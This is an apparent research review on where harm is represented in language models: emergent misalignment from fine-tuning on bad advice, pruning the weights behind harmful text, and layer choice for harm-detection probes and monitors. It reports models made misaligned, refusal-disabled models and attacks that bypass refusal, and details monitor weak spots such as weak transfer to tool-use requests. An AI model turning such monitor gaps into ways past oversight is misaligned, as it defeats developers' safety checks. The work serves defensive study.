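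The researchers trained both solutions in three forms at layer 24. One was a steering vector, which adds the same direction b to every activation. The other two were adapters of different sizes. An adapter leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a small trainable correction. In the smallest kind, of rank one, the correction consists of two vectors:

W x becomes W x + b (a · x)

The vector a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and b determines what it adds to the residual stream. In a narrow adapter, a could therefore detect medical questions and b could make the answer worse. The larger adapters had rank 32 and could combine 32 such pairs.

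A steering vector is the same for every input, so it can't detect anything. The narrow solution still worked as a steering vector, so layer 24, halfway through the model, has a direction that makes later layers produce bad advice about medicine but not about other subjects. General and specific solutions are both available at that layer, which contradicts the prediction that steering at a middle layer changes behaviour in all domains.

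Soligo and colleagues found advantages of the general solution that could explain why training tends to produce it. It fits the training data better, even with a smaller change to the model. When the researchers added random noise to the learned parameters, the narrow solution deteriorated faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, narrow models became generally misaligned. The general direction also influences the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text more strongly.

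It may seem odd that a general solution fits purely medical data better. One possible reason is that a narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a question as medical, and the training loss punishes such failures heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Suppose the narrow model gives it 0.95 for the 95 per cent of questions that it recognises, but 0.01 for the rest. Its average loss is

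0.95 · (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 · (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.28

A few mistakes therefore outweigh better performance on most questions. This explanation is still a conjecture, and it doesn't account for why models have an efficient direction for general misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) obtained a compatible result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, though they did not look for narrow solutions directly. They varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that kept the model better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well.

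Models do not always learn the general solution, however. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, training four models on harmless examples of sharing research data raised their rate of misaligned answers about personal privacy from at most 2.4 per cent to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent, but had little effect on general tests of misalignment. The change stayed narrow without a penalty. The training data did not push the models towards a malicious character, which may be why the behaviour spread only to questions that resembled the training examples.

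### Adapters at different depths

Both solutions exist at layer 24, but other layers may favour one of them. In a comment under the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo reported that steering the same 48-layer model with a difference-of-means direction caused the most misalignment at layers 20 to 28, or 42 to 58 per cent depth. Adapters trained on a single layer also worked best there. An adapter at layer 29, 30 or 31 could produce the narrow solution instead, but the model then gave little bad medical advice. Rank-one adapters at later layers did not work.

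One would expect this result if the middle layers represented harm in general and the following layers divided it by domain. It fits the hypothesis better than the other intervention findings because it comes from comparing layers within one model and shows a change from general to specific behaviour.

The observation about layers 29 to 31 is also very informal. Soligo introduced it with "it seems that" and gave no misalignment rates, plots or number of training runs. The narrow result may have occurred in only a few runs.

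A simpler explanation is that the later adapters learned little, and that weak training produces misalignment that looks narrow at any depth. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers are less malicious when the original model's activations for a question are further from those for the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A weakly trained model might therefore give some bad medical advice but still answer distant questions normally. When Soligo and colleagues diluted the bad medical advice with twelve times as much good advice on other subjects, general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

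One control would be to weaken an adapter at layer 24 until it gives as much bad medical advice as the one at layer 30, and then compare their general misalignment. If the weakened adapter also looked narrow, depth would not be the cause. Strengthening the adapter at layer 30 could also show whether it contains a weak version of the general solution. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, some models trained with too small a penalty on other subjects showed no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the learned parameters.

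Neither control would show that the later layers divide harm into several specific forms, because all the adapters in the comment seem to have been trained on medical advice. Testing this would require training separate adapters on medical, legal and financial advice at each layer. If the hypothesis is right, the three adapters should write similar directions at layer 24 and different ones at layer 30, and each layer-30 adapter should affect only its own domain.

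The adapters at the ends of the network may still contribute something. Soligo also mentions a model with adapters in every layer. Removing those in the first 12 and last 12 layers, half of the total, lowered misalignment by only about 25 per cent, so the middle half seems to matter most. But the researchers removed both ends together, so this result does not distinguish the effect of the early layers from that of the late ones.

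Results from adapters may also not apply to models whose developers train all the weights. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, training on insecure code caused broad misalignment when they used adapters but not when they trained all the weights. The adapters moved the activations towards the misaligned persona, while training all the weights of the same instruction-tuned model moved them away from it.

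Small features of the data can also have large effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in length between the good and bad answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. When the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A comparison of adapters at different layers would therefore need to use the same data, including the same answer lengths, in every domain.

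## Locating the production of harmful text

Orgad and colleagues set existing weights to zero to find out which ones a model needs to write harmful text. They found that different kinds of harmful text depend on shared weights, which are spread across layers in much of the network. Refusal depends on a much narrower band of layers. Ganguli and Moraffah replaced whole layers and traced harmful output to the late ones, though their results are hard to interpret.

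### Choosing the weights

Orgad and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They collected answers to 412 harmful AdvBench requests from copies of these models that no longer refused. For every weight W, they averaged the pruning score I(W), the weight times its gradient, over these answers. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss L by approximately

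L(W = 0) − L(W) ≈ −I(W)

If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Removing the weight raises L by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10 per cent less likely. Without the sign, the score would also select weights that make harmful answers less likely. The formula treats each weight separately, so it only approximates the effect of removing thousands of weights together.

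The researchers also scored the weights on 412 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Here they ignored the sign and protected every weight with a large effect in either direction. They then pruned

(top q per cent for harmful text) − (top p per cent for harmless text)

where the minus sign means leaving out any weight that is also in the second set. The protected set was 10 to 17.5 times as large as the set of candidates, depending on the model. What remained was the 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of parameters mentioned earlier.

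### Effects across kinds of harm

The researchers scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and 1 to a fully helpful harmful one. Under an attack that normally gets past refusal, pruning lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell by four percentage points in both models.

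Such tests miss some of the damage. After pruning, Llama refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2 per cent. The smaller Qwen model still answered most of them at length, but apologised first in 73 per cent of cases.

Llama also kept some ability to produce harmful text after pruning. When prompts contained at least 16 examples of harmful exchanges, the pruned model scored between 0.24 and 0.28, in one case slightly above the original model's score. The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05. Llama therefore seems to have another way to produce such text, at least when the prompt includes examples.

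Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms share weights by pruning weights selected with requests from one category and measuring the effect on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others they tested. For example, pruning weights selected for malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

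They also compared the weight sets directly at each layer, using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = (weights in both sets) / (weights in at least one set)

Two sets of 100 weights that share 25 have an index of 25/175, or 0.14. In all three models, the sets for two harm categories consistently overlapped more than the sets for a harm category and TriviaQA answers. This control is rather weak, since trivia answers are short and harmful answers are often long sets of instructions. Protecting the weights for Alpaca removes part of this difference, but comparing two harmless kinds of instructions, such as recipes and travel plans, would be more informative.

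Other controls show that the choice of weights matters. Pruning random sets with the same number of weights in each part of the model, and the same distribution of weight sizes, had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead of the highest-scoring ones also reduced harmful answers, but by less. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models. The selected weights are therefore not sharply separated from the rest, especially in Llama.

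The method does not isolate every ability equally well. Pruning the weights that mattered most for factual answers degraded harmful generation and factual knowledge at roughly the same rate. The researchers note that other abilities might still be as separable as harmful generation.

### Writing about harm and understanding it

The pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, although not perfectly.

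| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

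Llama's judgement became much less precise, and it wrongly called about a third of the harmless requests harmful. Both pruned models also refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, which would make much of their remaining understanding inaccessible in ordinary use. Orgad and colleagues had to bypass these refusals to measure the explanations.

In Llama, pruning could not remove the ability to recognise harm without a collapse in factual knowledge and coherent writing. After pruning, Qwen kept most other abilities but labelled almost every request harmless, while still refusing 81 per cent of the harmful ones. It may have lost the tendency to answer "yes" rather than the ability to recognise harm.

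The weight sets for generation, refusal, explanation and recognition hardly overlapped, with Jaccard indices below 0.033, but they were not fully independent in function. With its refusal disabled, Qwen sometimes gave fluent but absurd explanations, for instance that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

### The effect of safety training

Harmful generation becomes easier to separate from other abilities during training. Orgad and colleagues pruned six successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by at most ten percentage points. They tested all the checkpoints under one attack and also tested the later ones with refusal disabled.

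| Checkpoint | Reduction under the attack | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 55% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 78% | not tested |
| Training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Pruning a model just after it was trained on example answers worked largely by making it refuse more. From preference training onwards, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, pruning impaired the model's ability to generate harmful text even when it did not refuse. The researchers cannot tell whether preference training itself caused the change. The ten-point limit is generous for models that start with an accuracy of 33 to 45 per cent. With a five-point limit, the last two figures in the right-hand column fall to 83 and 73 per cent.

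Harmful generation was also easier to separate from general ability in larger Qwen2.5 models. The two were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant loss of general ability at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

The shared weights may therefore reflect what models have learned to refuse, not a concept of harm acquired from ordinary text. The new reluctance to give harmless financial advice fits this interpretation, because models learn to refuse some related requests, such as those about insider trading. So does the result for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. With refusal disabled and a ten-point limit, it showed a reduction of only 40 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for Llama. But the Qwen base models already showed reductions of more than 93 per cent under the simpler attack. Orgad and colleagues suspect that these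 models' pretraining text contained examples of aligned behaviour.

### A separate set for emergent misalignment

For emergent misalignment, Orgad and colleagues selected weights differently. They trained models on 5,000 examples of bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice and had them answer 1,000 further questions from the same domain. They used these answers to score the weights, removed the selected ones from the original model, and fine-tuned it.

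Pruning the selected weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment. In most cases, weights selected from one domain worked about as well for a model trained on another. The researchers counted only misaligned answers outside the training domain, so a reckless investment tip from the model trained on financial advice did not count. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice as readily as the unpruned ones, even on the questions used to select the weights. In contrast, when Nadaf removed a persona subspace, that also kept the model from learning the bad advice.

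Removing the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. This is a problem for an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, which attributed emergent misalignment to safety training compressing harmful abilities into shared weights. Each behaviour may have weights that several domains share, but the two sets of weights seem to have largely different functions. As in the earlier studies of bad advice, some of the transfer could also come from the shared task.

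### How many layers each behaviour needs

To find out where these weights act, Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning in only part of the network. They looked for the smallest run of consecutive layers in which pruning had the same effect as pruning throughout the model, to within 0.05 on the StrongREJECT score. They started with each half of the model and narrowed the range when a half succeeded. If neither did, they tried every other range of the same size. They decided in advance to call a behaviour localised only if pruning a quarter of the layers or fewer was enough.

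Refusal passed this test in all three models. Five to seven consecutive layers, or 11 to 16 per cent of the network, were sufficient. These layers were between the middle third and the upper half of the models. This broadly agrees with the earlier finding that the harm signal influences refusal most in Llama's middle layers.

Harmful generation did not pass in any model. The table gives scores after pruning different parts of each network, under a stronger attack than before. Lower scores mean pruning impaired harmful generation more.

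| Model | All layers | First half | Second half | Best range of half the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Only Llama had a half-sized range that worked, from layer 2 to layer 17 of 32, counting from zero. Pruning the first half missed the threshold by 0.01, while pruning the second half left the score at 0.67, the same as in the unpruned model. The weights that matter for harmful text in Llama are therefore mostly in the first half.

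Within the successful range, pruning any one of the tested groups of eight layers lowered the score by at most 0.06, to 0.61. Two such groups cover the whole range, so if their effects added up, pruning both would lower the score by at most 0.12, but the actual drop was 0.35. This suggests that layers can partly compensate for one another, and that harmful generation fails only when enough of them are pruned.

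The contrast with refusal is less clear than it looks, because the refusal search used weights from an older method that selects more than a thousand times as many. A few layers of that set contain far more weights than the entire set for harmful generation. Pruning so many weights in a few layers could disable a behaviour even if the model implements it across more layers. A fairer comparison would use sets of similar size.

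Refusal can also appear in different places depending on what researchers measure. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found information about harm in the middle layers of a multilingual model, but the change in activations that accompanies refusal grew steadily into the late layers. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 briefly made refusal words more likely, according to the logit lens, but this effect had disappeared by the output. A narrow band of weights may thus be necessary for refusal even though later layers mostly put it into words.

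### Shared weights without a shared feature

The transfer between harm categories does not show that models represent harm in general at one particular depth. In one model, requests for malware and for hate speech might both activate a single harm feature at layer 16, which all harmful text depends on. Another model might have no such feature, but each of its layers might contain a few weights that both kinds of text depend on. Removing the shared weights from every layer would stop both kinds of text in both models.

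The search across layers helps distinguish these cases. In the first model, removing the weights around layer 16 should be enough to stop the production of harmful text. Orgad and colleagues point out that their search would have found such a localised step, but it did not. This is evidence against a single narrow bottleneck for producing harmful text, though the middle layers could still contain a general harm feature useful for recognising harmful requests.

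Different types of harm can also share a feature without sharing weights. One set of weights could write a direction to the residual stream when the prompt concerns fraud, and another set could write the same direction when the prompt concerns malware. An SAE might find a single harm feature for both, but pruning one set of weights would leave the other intact.

Testing the hypothesis would require measuring transfer at different depths. If it is correct, weights selected for malware in the middle layers should also affect hate speech, while those in the late layers should affect only malware. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer with weights from all layers together. They compared overlap layer by layer, but drew no conclusion about whether it changes with depth. Because pruning a narrow range of layers has little effect, a transfer test would probably need to compare large parts of the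 network.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion about safety in weights. It compares the main directions in which different kinds of fine-tuning change a model's weights. The changes from safety training and harmful training were never the most similar pair at any layer in any model, although one might expect them to be if both acted on a common safety component. The two results are compatible, since a tiny set of individual weights need not stand out among the main directions of change in a weight matrix.

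### Replacing whole layers

Ganguli and Moraffah looked for the origin of harmful output using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a particular part of a system. They studied six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including base models without instruction tuning. Their prompts came in closely matched pairs, such as requests for tutorials on making a bomb and on making a book.

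They ran both prompts and recorded the probabilities of the next word. They then ran the harmful prompt again, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the harmless prompt, and calculated the indirect effect:

IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_replaced − P_harmless|

Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary, so it can't exceed 2. If the distance is 1.2 before the replacement and 0.9 after it, the indirect effect is 0.3. A negative indirect effect means the replacement moved the output further from the harmless one.

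In all six models, the effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the final layer. The positive effects came mainly from MLP blocks, not attention blocks. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late layers produce harmful content together with a signal about its harmfulness, and that the final layer uses this signal to allow or block the answer. A simple defence that steered the late layers improved protection by about 4 per cent.

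The near-zero and negative indirect effects suggest that the replacement changed only part of the residual stream, or that the positions in the two prompts did not line up. Later layers receive only the residual stream, so replacing it at every position with the one from a harmless prompt of equal length would reproduce the harmless output exactly. The indirect effect would then be large and positive at every layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this as a sanity check in a small model of a different type, where restoring the last layer's output at the position that produces the answer recovers the original answer completely, because no further layer follows.

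In the example of the bomb and the book, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's most likely next word for the harmful prompt was "calor", and replacing layer 22 or 24 changed it to "shelter". Neither word is a plausible start to a refusal or a tutorial, so the example does not support the claim that the model moved between refusing and complying. The study also lacks pairs of harmless prompts, such as requests for a book and a cake, so the late effect could reflect any change of topic.

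Ganguli and Moraffah also replaced small groups of neurons and found no clear peak in any layer. They take this as evidence that a few neurons control harmful output. But one would expect the same result if many neurons each made a small contribution.

### Why replacement and pruning can disagree

Even without these problems, replacing activations and pruning weights need not point to the same layers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the two methods measure generally unrelated quantities. For a component that contributes a_harmful to the output on a harmful prompt and a_harmless on a harmless one, the changes in the simplest case are

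replacement: a_harmless − a_harmful

removal: −a_harmful

If a component contributes 5 to the output on both the harmful and the harmless prompt, replacing its activation on the harmful prompt with the one from the harmless prompt has no effect, but removing the component lowers the output by 5. If it contributes 1 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless prompt, the same replacement lowers the output by 5, while removal lowers it by only 1. The middle layers could therefore have no indirect effect and still contain weights that a model needs to write harmful text.

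Replacing and removing a component can also give different results when components are redundant. If several components can each change the answer on their own, replacing any one of them has a large effect, but removing one has none because the others take over. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that replacing activations can identify one way to control a behaviour without showing that it is the only way or a necessary one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the result of patching in one direction does not predict the result in the other, so it would help to also copy activations from the harmful run into the harmless one.

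The two studies also measured different outputs. Ganguli and Moraffah looked only at the first word after the prompt, while Orgad and colleagues judged whole answers. Early layers may contribute throughout a harmful answer even if changing them hardly affects its first word. Because activations in a late layer include the output of earlier layers, a large effect there does not mean that the harmful content originated there.

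Research on factual knowledge gives another reason not to choose a layer for intervention from replacement experiments alone. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers where restoring activations recovered a fact with the layers where editing the weights changed it. After accounting for which layer was edited, the restoration results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in editing success.

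## Choosing a layer to monitor or to change

A developer can use a model's activations to detect harm or to change what the model does. A monitor needs a layer where harm is easy to read, even if the model doesn't use that information there. To change the model's behaviour, the developer needs to intervene at a layer where a small change alters the target behaviour and little else.

### Detection when harm is rare

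Llorente-Saguer tested how well a single direction detects harmful prompts in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. He fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. On average, the best type of direction had an AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7 per cent of harmful prompts at a cut-off that flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones.

These numbers look good, but most prompts that people send to a model are harmless. If a share p of all prompts is harmful, and a monitor detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of its alarms that are correct is

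precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Among a million prompts, the monitor would catch 797 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flag 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

Lowering the false alarm rate would improve precision far more than catching more of the harmful prompts. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, detected 99.6 per cent of them in the same test, but that detection rate would raise precision only to 9 per cent. For half of its alarms to be correct at its current detection rate, the probe could flag at most about 0.08 per cent of harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer's test set is too small to show whether the probe achieves this, because 0.08 per cent of its 750 harmless prompts is less than one prompt.

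AUROC does not show such differences because it averages over all cut-offs. The plain difference of means had an AUROC of 0.975, almost as high as the best direction's, but detected only 70.6 per cent of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. ShieldGemma, a classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 and detected 30.4 per cent.

Still, a probe adds only about four milliseconds to a model's normal computation, so a developer could use it as a first filter and pass the flagged prompts to a slower classifier. Llama Guard 3 detected 93.2 per cent of harmful prompts at 1 per cent false alarms. If its errors were unrelated to the probe's, it would also flag 743 of the 797 harmful prompts the probe had flagged and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, raising precision to 88 per cent. In practice, both would probably flag some of the same harmless prompts, such as questions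 about killing a computer process, so the gain would be smaller.

### Selecting one layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by training a probe on each layer and keeping the one whose probe best separates harmful from harmless validation prompts. Llorente-Saguer did this for the maximum over all tokens of the plain prompt and for the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned models, with detection rates at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

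| Model | Best layer, maximum over tokens | Harmful prompts detected | Best layer, last token | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22 of 24 | 83% | 12 of 24 | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22 of 24 | 79% | 18 of 24 | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 of 16 | 86% | 11 of 16 | 96% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 19 of 26 | 77% | 15 of 26 | 92% |

The selected layers range from 31 to 92 per cent depth, and changing how one reads the prompt can move the best layer by more than a third of the network. With the maximum over tokens, the choice of layer hardly mattered in three of the four model families, because AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onwards. There were only 50 harmful and 50 harmless validation prompts, so which of these similar layers ranked first may be due to chance.

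Qwen2.5 is the exception. With the maximum over tokens, AUROC fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, which include the whole middle of the model. Those layers still contained the information, since a score based on angles instead of projections kept an AUROC above 0.95 there, and the best last-token direction came from layer 12. Always probing the middle layer would therefore work for one method and fail for another in the same model.

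Detection was better at the last token in all four models, but this may be partly because activations there also reflect the model's upcoming refusal. The harmful test prompts were mostly plain requests, which instruction-tuned models tend to refuse. A monitor that relies on signs of refusal would be weakest when the model is about to comply, which is when a developer most needs it.

The best layer also depends on what the probe is meant to predict. *PRISM* (2026) studies models that call external tools, such as a program that sends e-mail, and looks for the layer that best predicts whether the model will make an unsafe tool call, rather than whether the request is harmful. At the last token before the response, the most accurate probes were at layer 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 21 of 34 in Ministral-3-8B and layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers selected these layers using 2,560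 validation responses per model, but those responses came from only 80 different inputs. The 32 responses to each input share the same activation because it was recorded before the model wrote anything.

A developer also has to repeat the selection after further training. When Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version, detection fell from 75.1 to 17.5 per cent. The loss was much smaller in the other three model families. Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights changed AUROC by at most 0.003, so a harm probe could still work on a model that no longer refuses.

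### Combining several layers

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe SIREN, a detector that uses many layers at once. They built it in four steps.

1. They averaged the activations at each layer over all tokens and trained a linear probe, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
2. From each layer, they kept the "safety neurons", the vector entries with the largest probe weights.
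3. They multiplied the entries from layer l by α_l = (F_l − F_min) / (F_max − F_min), where F_l is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The worst layer gets a weight of 0 and the best a weight of 1.
4. They trained a small neural network on all these entries together to classify text as harmful or safe.

The researchers compared each version of SIREN with guard models built on the same underlying model. Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, and they generate their verdict as text from the last layer alone. The table shows average F1 scores over seven benchmarks.

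| Underlying model | Guard model | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0 | 86.3 |

SIREN had an advantage because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks. Even so, the Qwen guard models did better on two of them. SIREN's stronger result was on a benchmark it was not trained on, in which annotators had labelled the reasoning of other models. It outperformed the guard models on all three sources of reasoning.

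Differences in setup may explain why these results seem to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's, in which Llama Guard 3 did better than the probe. His probe used one layer and 200 training prompts, and his test consisted of short, explicit requests, which guard models handle well.

It is less clear how much of SIREN's success comes from using several layers. In Qwen3-4B, probes on single layers peaked at an F1 score of about 79 in the middle of the model, and SIREN scored about 8 points higher. But the single-layer probes were linear, while SIREN's final classifier is a neural network, so a fair comparison would train the same kind of network on the best single layer. Removing the layer weights lowered the average score by only 1.3 points in the two models tested, and much of that drop came from one benchmark.

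There is a good reason to expect some benefit from several layers, but only if they make different errors. Suppose each layer's score separates harmful from harmless prompts by d standard deviations, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the scores of k layers gives a separation of

d · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If each layer's scores are normally distributed and the harmful and harmless means are two standard deviations apart (d = 2), a single layer detects 37 per cent of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Averaging four layers (k = 4) raises this to 44 per cent when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, and to 72 per cent when it is 0.3. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their errors are probably highly correlated.

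In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues train a small probe on every layer, discard layers whose probes respond similarly to attacks, and combine the rest in one classifier. Across seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, they report accuracy above 94 per cent even when attackers adapted their prompts to the detector, while ordinary moderation fell below 70 per cent. Using several layers may also help because a prompt that hides the signal at one layer does not necessarily hide it at the others.

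### MLP outputs or the residual stream

Most of these probes read the residual stream. In a forum post, Cappelli argues that developers should instead read the output of the MLP at 40 to 70 per cent depth, before the model adds it to the stream. He measured separation as one minus the cosine similarity between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. At layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, the separation was 0.39 for the MLP output and 0.06 for the residual stream. In five other models, it was 2 to 3.9 times as high for the MLP output as for the residual stream.

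This measure is a poor guide to how well a probe would work. Suppose the average harmful activation is (10, 1), the average harmless one is (10, −1), and single prompts vary by only 0.1 around these averages. The cosine similarity is 99/101, so the separation is just 0.02, yet a probe on the second entry would make no errors. Subtracting the shared 10 raises the separation to its maximum of 2, although the prompts are no easier to tell apart. The residual stream often contains large shared components like this, such as the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied.

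The data are also limited. The posted code contains eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I bake a cake?", and it reads the residual stream at every layer rather than the MLP outputs on which the main claim is based. The range of 40 to 70 per cent is just the span of the best layers in the six models listed.

Better evidence supports part of the claim. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares trained probes on chemistry requests in three models. Probes on MLP and attention outputs scored 7 to 12 per cent higher than those on the residual stream, on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false alarm rates. Shah and colleagues had also found a higher AUROC for attention outputs than for the residual stream. These outputs are therefore worth including when comparing layers, but neither result shows that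 the MLP or a fixed range of depths works best.

### A general probe or one per category

If a model represents all harm the same way at some layer, a probe at that layer should detect even kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. To test this, one could leave out a whole category, such as fraud, train the probe on the others and measure how much fraud it detects. None of the detection studies above reports this test. Llorente-Saguer held out entire datasets, but these cover many of the same kinds of harm as his training data. Jiao and colleagues merged all categories into "harmful" and left finer distinctions to future work.

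A general probe could therefore detect harmful prompts well on average but miss most of those in one category. Suppose each category's harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 3 standard deviations along the category's own direction, and activations vary equally in all directions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a probe for one category would detect 75 per cent of its prompts. For a general probe whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the category's, the separation would be 2.7 standard deviations and the detection rate 65 per cent. With a cosine of 0.4, the separation would be only 1.2 and the detection rate 13 per cent. In Olmo 3, the privacy direction was the furthest from the general one, so a general probe might miss most privacy violations.

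Separate probes avoid this problem but produce more false alarms. If k probes each flag a share f of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, at least one of them flags a share of

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 55 probes each flag 1 per cent of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, together they would flag about 42 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each probe could flag only about 0.02 per cent. Probes with similar directions would raise many of the same false alarms, so the total would be lower, but they would also add little to a general probe.

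A reasonable compromise is to use a general probe plus separate probes for categories that it misses or that are especially dangerous. Park and colleagues found that some category residuals affect harm judgements by themselves, which suggests that the separate probes could detect a signal that a general direction leaves out.

### Long conversations

Laboratory tests mostly use single requests, but harm can build up over a conversation whose individual messages look innocent. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied such conversations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. They generated the conversations with three automated attack methods and computed harm directions at eight layers of each model.

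Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on, and they were easiest to separate in the middle-to-late layers. Detection was generally worse when the model received only the latest message, or the conversation merged into a single message, than when it received the full conversation as separate messages. A monitor should therefore read activations from the original conversation and check every turn, since the first message may be too early to judge.

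Directions from single requests varied more between layers and were less reliable in early ones. Directions from different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarities, and a direction from one method worked less well on another. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that different attacks take different routes through a shared space of harm. But the directions might also represent each method's style, because they were derived by contrasting conversations that the method steered towards a harmful goal with ordinary dialogues about harmless goals. Either way, a developer would need to test a monitor on attack methods absent from its training data.

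### Requests that involve tools

Models that can call tools pose a different problem. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 per cent in conversation but only 10 per cent with tools. Part of the drop occurred as soon as the relevant tools were visible, even when the instructions told the model to answer in prose.

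The models still had information about the harm. Directions from conversations separated harmful from harmless tool requests with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91, and directions from tool requests did the same for conversations with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.94. But at the same harm score, models were less likely to refuse when they had tools, especially if the score was relatively low. A harm monitor could therefore catch requests that the model no longer refuses. Training that ties the harm and refusal signals together, as Chua and colleagues proposed, might also help, though they did not test it with tools.

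A direction fitted on conversations still transfers too weakly to tool requests for a monitor that has to avoid false alarms. In Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.947 on conversations and 0.809 on tool requests. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would detect 48 per cent of harmful conversations but only 14 per cent of harmful tool requests. A direction fitted on tool requests had a higher AUROC on them, 0.892, so training data should include both forms.

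The directions for the two forms seem to become less similar in later layers. The cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.71 at the deepest layer that Rodríguez and colleagues examined. An earlier layer might therefore suit a monitor that has to detect both forms, but this is untested because the researchers measured detection only at the deepest layer.

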